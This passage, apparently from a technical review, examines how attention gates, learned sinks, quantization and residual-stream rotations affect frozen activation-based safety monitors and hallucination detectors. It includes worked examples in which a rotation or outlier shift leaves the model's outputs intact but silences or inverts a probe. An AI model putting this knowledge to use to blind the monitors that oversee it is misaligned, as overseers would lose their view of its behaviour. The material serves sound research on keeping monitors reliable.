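The vector x is the current token's residual-stream vector after normalization, and w is learned. The weights aᵢ still sum to one. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same kind of gate and states that it changes how much each head contributes but not the softmax normalization. This formula has one gate per head, but Qiu and colleagues also tested a vector gate, with one value for each coordinate of the head's output.

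Gates in other places don't correspond to the sink weight as neatly. A gate on the value vectors gives each token i a factor gᵢ, and Wang proves that

Σ aᵢgᵢvᵢ = Z × Σ ãᵢvᵢ, where Z = Σ aᵢgᵢ and ãᵢ = aᵢgᵢ/Z

If the factor is 0 for the sink and 1 for every other token, Z equals 1 − a₀, so Fu and colleagues' identity is a special case. But each factor in a value gate depends only on the token that supplies the value, and Wang found that such gates leave the sink in place. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) explains that a gate after the weighted sum can suppress the same source for one receiving token and not for another. Sun, Canziani and colleagues removed sinks only with gates that depended on the current input and differed between heads or channels. A developer told that a new model has "gated attention" therefore still needs to find out where the gate is.

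### What a sink detector receives

Each design can reproduce the head's output from the numerical example. In the learned-sink version, b can't differ between the two cases, so the token scores must. With b fixed at 1, scores of 0, 0 and 1 give a gate of 0.63. Lowering each score by 2, to −2, −2 and −1, reduces the gate to 0.19 but doesn't change the renormalized weights. The gated version is idealized. It assumes that the first token has lost its special role and receives no weight, that the three content scores are the same in both cases, and that only the gate differs.

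| Design | Attention weights, gate 0.19 | Attention weights, gate 0.63 | Where the difference is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 0.81, 0.04, 0.04, 0.11 | 0.37, 0.13, 0.13, 0.37 | Weight on the first token |
| Learned sink, exported as used | 0.04, 0.04, 0.11 | 0.13, 0.13, 0.37 | Sum of the row |
| Learned sink, exported before the sink is applied | 0.21, 0.21, 0.58 | 0.21, 0.21, 0.58 | Sink term, which is missing from the export |
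| Gated attention, idealized | 0.21, 0.21, 0.58 | 0.21, 0.21, 0.58 | Gate |

In the gated case, no classifier that reads only this row can tell the two situations apart, however much labelled data it gets.

When a model has a learned sink, whether the recorded attention weights reveal it depends on the software. A copy of the model code, Hugging Face's *gpt-oss-20b-int4-g64-AutoRound / modeling_gpt_oss.py*, adds a column for the sink, applies the softmax, deletes the column and returns the remaining weights without rescaling them. The sink's weight is therefore one minus the sum of the row. Hugging Face's documentation page *GptOss* describes the exported table as having one column per token, with none for the sink. It also says that with Flex Attention, one of the faster attention programs, the software applies the sink only after the main computation. A tool that captured the weights before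 that step would record rows that sum to one and show no sign of the sink.

A frozen SinkProbe could misclassify inputs even with the better kind of export. When the head is nearly idle, the largest weight in the row rises with ordinary softmax (0.81 against 0.37) but falls with a learned sink (0.11 against 0.37). Because the signal has the opposite sign, a classifier that had learned to treat a high top score as a warning would give its lowest risk scores to the inputs it should flag. SinkProbe averages each column over many rows, so the size of the effect depends on how many tokens behave like the one in the example.

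### When the feature vector no longer fits

A change in the number of softmax heads also breaks SinkProbe's classifier. If a successor to Mistral Nemo kept softmax attention in only every fourth layer, the classifier's input at k = 10 would shrink from 12,800 features to 3,200. The model card lists 64 heads per layer for both gpt-oss models, with 24 layers in the smaller and 36 in the larger, so at the same k their inputs would have 15,360 and 23,040 features.

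This is the less harmful of the two failures, since the program stops with an error. A developer could silence the error by padding or cutting the vector, but that would be a mistake because each weight in the classifier belongs to one particular head, and heads in separately trained models do not correspond. A model with 20 layers of 64 heads would also give 12,800 features, so an old classifier would accept them and produce meaningless scores.

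Some features also change meaning while the count stays the same. In gpt-oss, every second layer restricts each token to a window of 128 tokens. In a text of 1,280 tokens, only the first 128 can attend to the first token in those layers, so its sink score there cannot exceed 0.1. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that sinks in the smaller gpt-oss model rise and fall from layer to layer, and suggests these windows as the cause. A classifier retrained on this model would have to handle features that, in half of the layers, depend on the length of the text.

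### Reading the gate instead

The obvious repair is to train a new classifier on the gate, or on the missing softmax weight. The identity gives reason to expect this to work. In an ordinary model, the first token's sink score is the average of a₀ over all tokens in the text, so a head's average implicit gate is one minus that score. In the earlier three-token example, the first token scored 0.83, so the average gate is 0.17. A logistic regression can make the same predictions from either number. Binkowski and colleagues found that the first token's score alone is informative.

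Reading the gate could also take less compute than reading sink scores. Fast attention programs can return L for each token, and σ(L − b) then gives the gate in a learned-sink model. Fu and colleagues used this shortcut to train models with a penalty on uneven gates, which added less than 2% to training time. The same shortcut works for the first token of an ordinary model. In gated attention with one gate per head, the model already computes the gate value.

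When a head has one gate per coordinate, the developer has to decide how to summarize the gates. Qiu and colleagues' models have 128 coordinates per head, and Fu and colleagues average the gates over the coordinates when they analyse Qwen3-Next. Averaging loses information, since gates of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same mean as gates of 0.5 and 0.5 but let through different parts of the output.

Even in the best case, the repair replaces only one feature per head, the score of the strongest sink, and leaves out the lower-ranked sinks that improved SinkProbe's results.

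The identity relates two quantities inside one head on one input. A developer would like to claim that a new model, trained separately, will close its gates on the same texts on which the old model used its sinks, but the identity doesn't imply this. In Fu and colleagues' 2-billion-parameter models, when trained in the usual way, the same small group of heads had high average gates on every dataset. These averages could hide differences between right and wrong answers, but they suggest that a gate's value may depend largely on the head and only a little on the input.

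An explicit gate also depends on different information from an implicit one. The implicit gate σ(L − s₀) depends on how well the query matches each token in the context, so it can close when nothing there is relevant. The explicit gate σ(x·w) depends on the current token's vector before this layer's attention runs. Earlier layers may have added the relevant information to that vector, but this isn't guaranteed. The difference could matter a great deal for a hallucination detector, which is meant to catch answers that the context doesn't support.

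Gates can also filter, suppressing unwanted content in what a head reads. Wang distinguishes this from abstention, where the head outputs nothing. In models of 350 million parameters, a learned sink lowered the loss by 0.0103 nats, and adding a value gate lowered it by a further 0.0084 or 0.0089, depending on the type of gate. The sink's figure has a standard error of 0.0084, so comparisons with it are imprecise. But the value gate still helped when the model already had a way to abstain, which suggests that readings from the gate would mix the two functions. Wang argues that a gate computed from the query and applied to the output can abstain but can't filter individual values, so this concern is weaker for the design that Qiu and colleagues favour.

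A model may also have several gates at once. Fu and colleagues note that the first token in DeepSeek-V4 can still receive substantial attention even though the model has a learned sink, and that implicit gates may form alongside explicit ones. If a gated model has a leftover sink with a near-zero value vector, the head's output is multiplied by σ(x·w)(1 − a₀), where σ(x·w) is the explicit gate and a₀ is the sink's attention weight. With a gate of 0.5 and a sink weight of 0.6, the output is multiplied by 0.2, so a monitor that read only the explicit gate would overestimate the output by a factor of 2.5. Fu and colleagues suggest searching for leftover sinks among tokens with high attention and short value vectors.

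A more serious objection is that the identity does not hold for the sinks most useful to SinkProbe, which have large value vectors. Fesser and colleagues distinguish no-op sinks, whose values are near zero, from broadcast sinks, whose values are as large as those of ordinary tokens and which add a shared vector to many tokens. In image models trained for 50 epochs, gated attention reduced no-op sinks from 0.25 to 0.00 per image but increased broadcast sinks from 0.09 to 3.80. These models, unlike language models, let every image patch attend to every other, so the numbers may not carry over. If the pattern does, the sinks most useful to SinkProbe could remain in a gated model's attention weights, and a monitor that read only the gates would miss them.

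Something similar may happen with learned sinks. The phantom key has a value of zero, so it can replace a no-op sink but cannot add anything to the residual stream. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* proposes that gpt-oss still relies on massive activations at the first token for this reason. A retrained monitor should therefore probably keep the token-level sink scores and add the gates.

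Later changes to the model could disturb the new signal too. *Heads of Security* (2026) adds trainable gates to gpt-oss to make it more resistant to prompt injection, and notes that shifting the scores of all content tokens, but not the sink's, changes how attention divides between the content tokens and the sink. In the example with b = 1, halving the exponential of each content token's score lowers the gate from 0.63 to 0.46 but leaves the renormalized weights unchanged. A monitor with a threshold on the missing weight would need recalibration after such an update.

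Comparing an ordinary and a gated model trained on the same data could settle much of this. One classifier would read sink scores in each model, another would read the gates in the gated model, and a third would read only the text of the answers. If the signal has moved to the gates, the gate classifier should do about as well as the sink-score classifier does in the ordinary model, and the sink-score classifier should do worse in the gated model. Fu and colleagues have already trained suitable sets of models with up to 2 billion parameters, but the largest solved only about 10% of the problems in GSM8K, so the comparison would need easier questions or larger models.

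## What rescaled or rotated coordinates do to a linear probe

A linear probe on the residual stream reads only each token's vector, so a new attention gate or softmax affects it only by changing that vector. Because the probe's weights are fixed, it works only if every coordinate keeps its scale and position. The model can behave exactly as before even when coordinates shrink or move, because its later layers, unlike the probe, can compensate.

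### Small weights on large coordinates

Rescaling or rotating coordinates matters most for outlier dimensions. *SmoothQuant* (Xiao, Lin et al., 2022) reports that outliers in the inputs to a model's layers are about 100 times larger than most values.

Suppose a linear probe reads two coordinates, one ordinary and one outlier. The ordinary coordinate is about 1 on harmful requests and −1 on harmless ones, and its weight is 1. The outlier is about 60 on every request, and its weight is 0.1. With a bias of −6, a harmful request scores 1 + 6 − 6 = 1 and a harmless one scores −1 + 6 − 6 = −1, so a threshold of 0 separates them. Now suppose an update shrinks the outlier to 40, and the later layers compensate by weighting it 1.5 times as heavily. The model's answers stay the same, but the two scores fall to −1 and −3, so the probe flags nothing. The AUC is still 1 because harmful requests still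 score higher than harmless ones. The change in the outlier caused this failure, although its smaller weight would have made it look like the less important coordinate.

Training can give weight to an outlier coordinate because outliers vary a little, whereas a perfectly constant one would not help tell requests apart. Macocco and colleagues linked outliers to common words, and harmful and harmless examples may differ in how many common words they contain. Training also usually penalizes large weights, which favors coordinates where the classes differ more. If the two classes differ by 10 in an outlier coordinate and by 1 in an ordinary one, the outlier needs only a tenth of the weight to move the score equally far, and a penalty on squared weights is a hundred times smaller.

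A designer could leave out the outliers, preferably before training the probe. *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models* (2023) describes an experiment on BERT in which zeroing the outlier weights after fine-tuning hurt performance significantly, but the model recovered most of its performance when the zeroing came before fine-tuning. A probe might adapt in the same way, though this is only an analogy.

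### Old means and standard deviations

The more common remedy is to standardize each coordinate before training, using its mean μ and standard deviation σ over the training examples:

z = (x − μ)/σ

Standardizing each coordinate as z = (x − μ)/σ gives an outlier with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 5 a mean of 0, like every other coordinate, so it loses its advantage under the weight penalty. But μ and σ become part of the probe, because a weight w on z is the same as a weight w/σ on x plus a constant. Freezing the probe therefore also fixes μ and σ.

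If the outlier shrinks from 60 to 40 but the probe still uses the old mean of 60 and standard deviation of 5, a typical request gets z = (40 − 60)/5 = −4. With a weight of 0.5, every score drops by 2. If the old standard deviation were 0.5 instead, z would be −40 and every score would drop by 20. Standardizing can therefore make a probe more sensitive to a shift in a coordinate that hardly varied during training.

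Recomputing the mean and standard deviation on the updated model can repair this without labels. If the update multiplied the outlier by two thirds, its new mean is 40, its new standard deviation is 3.33, and z is unchanged. However, the new examples need the same mix of classes as the old ones, as Shire and Kim (2026) point out in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. Suppose half the training requests were harmful, so the ordinary coordinate had a mean of 0. If an operator recomputes the mean from harmless traffic alone, it becomes −1, and a typical harmless request moves from −1 to 0, halfway to the old harmful value of 1.

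Published tests differ in whether they make this correction. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, standardizes the successor models' activations with the original model's statistics, so the results include any error those statistics introduce.

### Which tokens the probe reads

Only a few tokens have massive activations, so many probes never read them, but a probe that averages over the whole prompt includes them. In Llama 2 7B, the first token can have a value of around 2,000 in one coordinate, which adds about 20 to that coordinate's average over a 100-token prompt and about 2 over a 1,000-token prompt. The average therefore varies with prompt length, and a probe trained on harmful examples that were longer than the harmless ones could learn to use this. If an update then removed the massive activation, as a change of attention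 mechanism can, the probe would lose that part of its score.

A probe that leaves out the first token keeps that token's massive activation from entering the score directly, though the activation can still influence later tokens through attention. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) uses only the final token of the prompt, and Tsatsos averages over the last eight. For safety monitoring, *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) averages over the tokens of the model's answer. None of these methods includes the first token of a normal prompt.

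Large coordinates also distort cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which researchers often use to compare activations. The vectors (60, 3, 4) and (60, −3, −4) have a cosine of 0.986. Without the first coordinate, they point in opposite directions and have a cosine of −1. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) studied this sensitivity in language models and concluded that outlier dimensions obscure the quality of a model's representations.

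This bears on anchored probes, which Bakker and Louizos designed to work across models. An anchored probe describes an example x by its angles to a fixed set of reference examples aᵢ:

angle = arccos(x·aᵢ / (length of x × length of aᵢ))

If an update rotates all the vectors together, the angles between them don't change and the probe gives the same score. Rescaling one coordinate changes the angles, especially when that coordinate is an outlier. The main version of the method joins the vectors from all layers before it computes the angle, so layers with longer vectors affect the angle more.

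### How quantization methods treat coordinates

The simplest quantization methods round only the weights. GPTQ (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) works through the model layer by layer, rounding some weights and adjusting those not yet rounded to keep the layer's output on sample texts as close as possible to the original. NF4, a 4-bit format from *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023), stores the weights in small blocks, each with its own scale, and converts them back to 16 bits for every multiplication. Both methods add a small error to the residual stream but don't change what each coordinate means. This fits Duan's measurements, in which the median AUC of frozen probes fell by less than 0.01 under quantization.

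*AWQ* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) also rounds only weights, but first multiplies the most important ones by a factor s and divides the matching inputs by s. This leaves the product unchanged and reduces the rounding error on those weights. In a 3-bit version of OPT 6.7B, multiplying the most important 1% of channels by 2 lowered perplexity from 23.54 to 11.92.

Rounding the activations too is harder because the largest value sets the size of the rounding step. With 4 bits and an outlier of 60, the step is 60/7, or about 8.6, and every value below 4.3 in magnitude becomes zero. With 8 bits the step is about 0.47. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (Sathyanarayanan and Xu, 2026) found that deleting small values this way harms a model's ability to retrieve facts from its context far more than random noise of the same size. A safety signal spread over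 many small coordinates could suffer too, but the paper didn't test probes.

SmoothQuant moves the difficulty from activations to weights. It divides coordinate j of a layer's input by

sⱼ = (largest activation)^α / (largest weight)^(1 − α)

and multiplies the matching weights by sⱼ. With α = 0.5, a largest activation of 64 and a largest weight of 1, sⱼ is 8, and both maxima become 8. Whether a probe notices depends on where it is attached. *SmoothQuant+* (2023) describes folding the division into the normalization step in Code Llama, which comes after the residual stream. A probe on the residual stream still receives the outlier at full size, while a probe on the normalized vector receives it at an eighth of its old size. The second probe needs its weight on that coordinate multiplied by 8. AWQ's scaling raises the same issue, since Lin and colleagues say that software can usually fold it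 into the preceding operation.

QuaRot and SpinQuant change the residual stream itself. They build on a theorem in *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024). Let Q be an orthogonal matrix, one that preserves all lengths and angles. If every matrix that writes to the residual stream applies Q to its output, and every matrix that reads from the stream first undoes Q, the model's output is unchanged. Normalization doesn't interfere, because it divides a vector by its length, which Q doesn't change.

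*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami et al., 2024) uses a random rotation Q that mixes all coordinates about equally, so that no single one remains an outlier. *SpinQuant* (Liu, Zhao et al., 2024) trains Q on 800 text samples, because the choice of rotation affects accuracy. Among 100 random rotations of a 4-bit Llama 2 7B, the best gave an accuracy 13 points above the worst. Rotation cut kurtosis, a measure of extreme values that is about 3 for a bell curve, from above 200 in many layers to about 3.

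### A rotation that breaks the probe and not the model

Two coordinates are enough to show what this does to a frozen probe. Let the first coordinate be an outlier of 10 on every request, and let the second be 2 on harmful requests and −2 on harmless ones. The model outputs the sum of the two, and the probe, with weights (0, 1) and a threshold of 0, reads only the second. The rotation is the smallest one that QuaRot describes:

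new x₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2

new x₂ = (x₁ − x₂)/√2

This is a reflection, but the quantization papers call any orthogonal matrix a rotation. The model's own weights change from (1, 1) to (√2, 0).

| | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Activation before | (10, 2) | (10, −2) |
| Model output before | 12 | 8 |
| Probe score before | 2 | −2 |
| Activation after | (8.49, 5.66) | (5.66, 8.49) |
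| Model output after | 12 | 8 |
| Frozen probe after | 5.66 | 8.49 |
| Rotated probe after | 2 | −2 |

The frozen probe now flags both requests and ranks the harmless one higher, so its AUC has gone from 1 to 0, and changing the threshold can't fix that. Rotating the probe's weights in the same way gives (0.71, −0.71) and restores both scores exactly. This works in any number of dimensions because Qw·Qx = w·x for any rotation Q. For a probe with standardized inputs, the developer first has to convert its weights to raw coordinates, because the old means and standard deviations were computed along the original axes.

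In a real model, a rotation would usually make the probe's scores useless rather than reverse them. When Q is a random rotation of 4,096 coordinates, the cosine between the probe's old weights and the correct new ones is typically around 1/√4096, or 0.016. Rebuilding the same quantized model with a different random Q would break the probe again.

A method labeled "QuaRot" may or may not rotate the residual stream. Sathyanarayanan and Xu use QuaRot's rotation but apply it just before rounding each layer's input and undo it afterwards, so the residual stream keeps its old axes. The exact repair doesn't remove the error from rounding, and the theorem covers only models that normalize by length alone. Older models also subtract the average of the coordinates, and converting them to length-only normalization removes that average from the residual stream.

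A developer who doesn't know Q can estimate it by running the same texts through both versions and fitting the rotation that best aligns the activations. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) did this for small transformers trained from different random seeds. A sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as combinations of learned features, failed when moved from one model to another. A single rotation, fitted on 1,024 sequences, brought the share of variance the autoencoder explained to within 0.025 of its original level at every internal site. For real updates, however, Shire and Kim found that a fitted rotation often left the false-positive rate off target.

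### Detectors that use outliers on purpose

A search of preprints found no detector built on outlier dimensions or massive activations. There is some reason to build one, since *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (2023) argues that outlier dimensions carry useful information. But if someone rotated the model, a detector that reads particular outlier coordinates would no longer receive the signal it was built on.

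The nearest example is the hallucination detector in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (Singh, Paudel and Roy, 2026). One of its 18 features is the length of the residual-stream vector, which depends mostly on the largest coordinates. A rotation doesn't change this length, which is 10.2 before and after in the two-coordinate example. Updates to the model that wrote the text don't affect the detector either, because it runs the finished text through a separate, smaller model and uses that model's activations. Changes to the smaller model could still affect it.

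### Why a high cosine is weak evidence

To check whether a safety signal has survived quantization, researchers often compute the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones, in the original and in the quantized model, and report the cosine between the two directions. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, objects that nobody can interpret this number without knowing how precise the two estimates were. Two estimates of the same direction, from separate halves of the data in an unchanged model, have an expected cosine of about

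1/(1 + 4/κ), where κ = nρ²/d

Here n is the number of examples per class, d is the number of coordinates, and ρ is the distance between the class averages divided by the typical spread within a coordinate. Varshney measured a ρ of about 61 at one layer of Qwen2.5 1.5B, where d = 1,536. With 89 examples per class, κ is 218 and the expected cosine is 0.982.

Varshney applies this to a cosine of 0.996 that Chhabra and Khalili published for Llama 2 7B without giving the sample size. Extrapolating ρ to that model in two ways, Varshney estimates that an unchanged direction would give a cosine between 0.958 and 0.984 with 100 examples per class, and between 0.996 and 0.998 with 1,024. So 0.996 could mean that the direction didn't move, or that it moved more than sampling error can explain. The extrapolation is based on one small model and one pair of datasets.

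Varshney then simulated quantizing the weights of Qwen2.5 1.5B and compared each cosine with the agreement between halves of the data inside the same quantized model. At 8 bits the cosine was 0.9999, and the test detected no movement. At 4 bits it was 0.965, below the expected 0.980 with a spread of 0.005, so the direction had rotated. The test can't detect a drop smaller than about 0.01, so it can't rule out a smaller change at 8 bits.

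A developer can't tell from the cosine alone whether the probe still works, even if the cosine is measured precisely. A cosine of 0.965 is an angle of about 15 degrees, which leaves a component of 0.26 at right angles to the correct direction. If the activations average 60 along that component, perhaps because of an outlier, scores shift by about 16 on average. If they average zero and hardly vary there, the rotation does little harm. *Proxy Metrics Can Hide Downstream Collapse* (2026) reports a high cosine alongside serious failures in a model that outlines cells in microscope images. After 8-bit quantization, the cosine with the original outputs was 0.944, but the model marked no cells in 36% of the images.

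Cosines and AUC also do not show whether an update has shifted the scores or weakened the signal. Varshney simulated both with artificial data. "Signal × 0.6" means that the activation's component along the probe's direction shrank to 60% while the noise in other directions stayed the same. Halving every score would instead shrink signal and noise together and leave the AUC unchanged.

| Simulated change | AUC | Accuracy, old threshold | Accuracy, new threshold | Slope |
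|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.804 | 0.735 | 0.719 | 1.00 |
| Large shift | 0.804 | 0.550 | 0.719 | 1.00 |
| Signal × 0.6 | 0.759 | 0.675 | 0.685 | 0.69 |
| Signal × 0.3 | 0.670 | 0.579 | 0.635 | 0.45 |

After the large shift, accuracy fell close to chance, but the AUC did not show this drop. A new threshold recovered 91% of the lost accuracy, but only 17% to 37% when the signal was weaker.

The last column comes from a check that needs no labels. The developer scores the same prompts with both versions of the model and fits a line that predicts the new scores from the old ones. A slope near 1 with a changed intercept points to a shift in the scores, which a new threshold can mostly fix. A slope well below 1 suggests a weaker signal, but uniformly smaller scores would also lower the slope, so the developer needs the AUC on labelled examples to tell the two apart.

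## Pretraining experiments with gated attention and modified softmax

In theory, an explicit gate can serve the same function as an attention sink, but training could still leave the gate unused and produce sinks as before. Researchers have tested this by training sets of models on the same data with the same schedule, changing only the attention mechanism. If sinks vanish from one model in a set, the mechanism is the likely cause. Comparing released models can't isolate the mechanism's effect because they usually also differ in size, data and training time.

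### Where the gate sits

Qiu and colleagues ran the largest comparison, with more than 30 variants of two base models. One has 1.7 billion parameters, and the other has 15 billion but uses only about 2.5 billion for each token. The researchers placed gates on the queries, keys, values, the output of each head's weighted sum, and the final output that combines all heads.

In the larger model, perplexity was 6.03 without a gate, and gates on the queries, keys or combined output hardly improved it. A gate on the values lowered it to 5.82, and one after the weighted sum to 5.76. Extra parameters don't explain the gain, since using the same number for additional query heads only lowered perplexity to 5.95.

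The table shows how several gates affected attention sinks and massive activations. The activation column gives the largest value in the residual stream, averaged over layers.

| Gate | Average gate value | Attention to first token | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% | 1,053 |
| After the weighted sum, one per coordinate | 0.116 | 4.8% | 94 |
| After the weighted sum, one per head | 0.172 | 7.3% | 98 |
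| After the weighted sum, shared by all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% | 286 |
| On the values | 0.221 | 29.7% | 125 |
| After the weighted sum, same for every input | 0.335 | 36.4% | 471 |
| After the weighted sum, never below 0.5 | 0.653 | 45.1% | 892 |

A gate also makes the model more expressive, because it puts a nonlinear step between two matrices that would otherwise act as one. The last row is the most useful for separating this effect from the gate's ability to switch a head off. Its gate was confined to values between 0.5 and 1, which kept the added expressiveness but prevented the gate from closing. Perplexity still improved to 5.90, but the sink came back almost completely. Heads therefore lose their sinks when the gate can close, and added expressiveness alone is not enough to remove them.

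In the models with the best gate, the first token still receives 4.8% of attention, so Qiu and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they call these models free of attention sinks. That is several times the roughly 0.7% the first token would receive on average if every token in a 1,000-token text spread its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it. The gate cut attention to the first token from 83% to 4% in one middle layer, but in the last layer it strengthened an existing tendency to focus on individual tokens. If a detector reads sink scores from every layer, most of its features would therefore be much smaller, and some might be larger.

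Sun, Canziani and colleagues repeated the test in models with 7 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens. They measured the share of attention heads with a sink, meaning a token in the first half of the text that receives more than 30% of the attention on average. Gates computed from the current token's residual-stream vector cut this share from 46.0% to 4.5% when each coordinate had its own gate, and to 6.4% when each head had its own. A single gate shared by all heads cut it only to 31.2%, which matches the pattern in the larger model.

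Static gates removed far fewer sinks. When the gate was the same for every input, between 41% and 44% of heads still had a sink. A gate based on the token's position left 41.1%, and one based on the token's original embedding, which contains no context, left 31.1%. The gate has to respond to the preceding context, as the weight on a sink does. All of these models had a perplexity between 10.0 and 10.2, so a developer could not tell from perplexity whether a model still has sinks.

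### Sinks and massive activations come apart

Attention sinks and massive activations usually occur at the same tokens, but in several comparisons of matched models, a redesign changed one much more than the other.

| Change to the model | Sink measure | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| 15 billion parameters: gate on the values | 46.7% → 29.7% | 1,053 → 125 |
| 7 billion: outputs normalized, inputs normalized only for queries and keys | 46.0% → 42.0% | 3,818 → 92 |
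| 7 billion: normalization replaced by a bounded function of each coordinate | 46.0% → 61.0% | 3,818 → 153 |
| 7 billion: training loss only from position 1,024 on | 46.0% → 13.0% | 3,818 → 38,470 |

In the first row, the sink measure is attention to the first token, and in the others it is the share of heads with a sink. Changing the normalization cut the largest activation by a factor of 25 to 40 but left the sinks in place or made them more common. Leaving early positions out of the loss removed most sinks but increased the largest activation tenfold.

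The gate shared by all heads also reduced massive activations more than it reduced attention sinks, but it is weaker evidence than the gate on the values. Qiu and colleagues measured a drop in activations from 1,053 to 286, but they say in an appendix that the massive activations in that model are comparable to those in the original.

If a new model has no activation outliers, a developer can therefore infer something about its residual stream and how easy it is to quantize, but little about whether a sink-based detector such as SinkProbe will still work.

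Ordinary training choices can also shift both quantities. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues doubled the training data to 200 billion tokens, the share of heads with a sink rose from 46.0% to 63.3%, and the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 1,848. Turning off weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, raised the largest activation to 12,275 and lowered the share of heads with a sink to 33.8%. A successor with the same architecture can therefore have quite different sinks if its developer trained it for longer.

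### How the gate acts during training

*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* offers a reason why gates shrink massive activations, based on gradients, the signals that tell the training algorithm how to change each part of the model. Gradients flow backwards along the attention weights. If 1,000 later tokens each put half of their attention on the first token, gradients from all of them reach its value vector, with a total weight of 500. A gate after the weighted sum also scales each of these contributions. For the value vector of token s,

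length of gradient ≤ B × Σₜ aₜₛκₜ

where aₜₛ is the attention that token t puts on s, κₜ is the largest gate value in the head at token t, and B is an upper limit on the incoming gradients. If every gate is at 0.1, the total weight in the example drops from 500 to 50.

The researchers trained a gated and an ungated model, each with 410 million parameters. The gate reduced average attention to the first token from 8.4% to 1.3%. The gradient at the first token's value vector fell from 25.4 to 5.7 times the average for other tokens, and the largest activation fell from 320 to 67.

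These three quantities fell together, but that alone doesn't show that the gate acts on gradients directly. To test this, the researchers took a gated Qwen model with 1 billion parameters, held its attention weights and incoming gradients fixed, and recomputed the first token's gradient as if the gate were absent. The gradient was much larger without the gate in every layer, so the gate weakens it even when the sink is unchanged.

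This could explain how activations can shrink while sinks remain. The same reasoning should apply to a gate on the values, which also multiplies the gradient that reaches the sink's value vector, but the paper did not analyse that design. Chen and Yao (2026) propose the final step, that concentrated gradients lead to massive activations. The experiments are consistent with this step but do not test it separately.

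### Changing the softmax itself

A designer can also drop the rule that attention weights sum to one instead of adding a gate. Gu and colleagues did this with sigmoid attention, and their models developed no sinks. They also trained a version that divides the sigmoid weights by their total, so that they sum to one again, and sinks returned. Both versions used the sigmoid function, which suggests that the sum-to-one rule is responsible for the sinks.

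Clipped softmax, which Bondarenko and colleagues introduced, keeps the usual formula but stretches the weights slightly and cuts off the ends:

new weight = clip((ζ − γ) × old weight + γ, 0, 1)

Here ζ is at least 1 and γ is zero or slightly negative. With ζ = 1 and γ = −0.03, a softmax weight of 0.02 becomes −0.009, which is clipped to exactly 0, and a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.485. A head can therefore ignore a token completely without an enormous gap between scores. Bondarenko and colleagues attribute outliers to the need for such gaps.

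Softpick, by Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), goes further and lets a head give every token a weight of zero:

aᵢ = max(0, exp(sᵢ) − 1) / Σⱼ |exp(sⱼ) − 1|

With scores of 1, 0 and −1, the numerators are 1.72, 0 and 0, and the denominator is 1.72 + 0 + 0.63 = 2.35, so the weights are 0.73, 0 and 0. If all scores are negative, all weights are zero and the head's output is zero. Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji report no attention sinks or massive activations in their models.

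These designs support the same explanation as the gates, but in a different way. For a monitor, they are more like learned-sink attention than like gates, because part of the signal may stay in the attention table as rows that sum to less than one.

### Two results that seem to disagree

Two later studies appear to contradict the finding that gates remove sinks and massive activations. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) added the same kind of gate to very small models and found no clear effect on sinks. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (Su, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that gates made massive activations smaller in hybrid models but did not change where they occur.

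| Model | Measure | Without gate | With gate | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 billion parameters | Attention to first token | 46.7% | 4.8% | 1,053 → 94 |
| 7 billion | Heads with a sink | 46.0% | 4.5% | 3,818 → 202 |
| 410 million | Attention to first token | 8.4% | 1.3% | 320 → 67 |
| About 1 million | Attention to first token | 31.6% | 26.1% | 75 → 36 |
| 340 million, hybrid | Peaks located just before full attention | 100% | 100% | Much lower |

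The groups define their measures differently, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

Rizwan and colleagues trained eight-layer models on an artificial task of finding a value in a string of symbols. They trained each model from three random starting points for 1,500 steps, or about 2.3 million tokens. Their set of measurements, SinkProbe, is unrelated to the hallucination detector of the same name. The ungated models put 45.5%, 8.9% and 40.5% of their attention on the first token, so the drop in the average from 31.6% to 26.1% with gating could easily be chance. The researchers call the comparison inconclusive.

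They also found that the effect was probably weak because their gates stayed mostly open, with an average value of 0.686 compared with 0.116 in the best 15-billion-parameter model. This agrees with the earlier experiment in which Qiu and colleagues did not let the gate fall below 0.5, where the gate averaged 0.653 and the first token kept 45.1% of the attention. A gate that never closes does not replace the sink, whatever the size of the model. Training for longer might have closed the small models' gates, but nobody has tested this. Developers can use the average gate value to check quickly whether a new model uses its gates.

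Variation between starting points is also a problem for the larger studies, because they report only one result per design. A tenfold drop in two independent sets of large models is hard to attribute to chance, but smaller differences, such as 4.8% versus 7.3%, may not mean anything.

In a second experiment, Rizwan and colleagues kept the ungated architecture and changed only the training loss. When the model had to predict every token, 31.6% of attention went to the first token. When it had to predict only the final answer, the share was 4.9%, and accuracy was about the same (33.3% against 32.0%). They conclude that the training objective produces the sink and the architecture does not. The larger experiments contradict the claim about architecture, since changing only the attention mechanism removed most sinks under the ordinary objective. A better explanation is that sinks need both a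 softmax that forces each head's attention weights to sum to one and many positions where the model must make a prediction but has little useful to attend to. This is also consistent with the 7-billion-parameter models losing most of their sinks when early positions were excluded from the loss.

Fine-tuning often computes the loss only on answers. A short period of such training probably doesn't remove the attention sinks formed in pretraining, since Sun, Canziani and colleagues cite evidence that sinks persist through instruction tuning.

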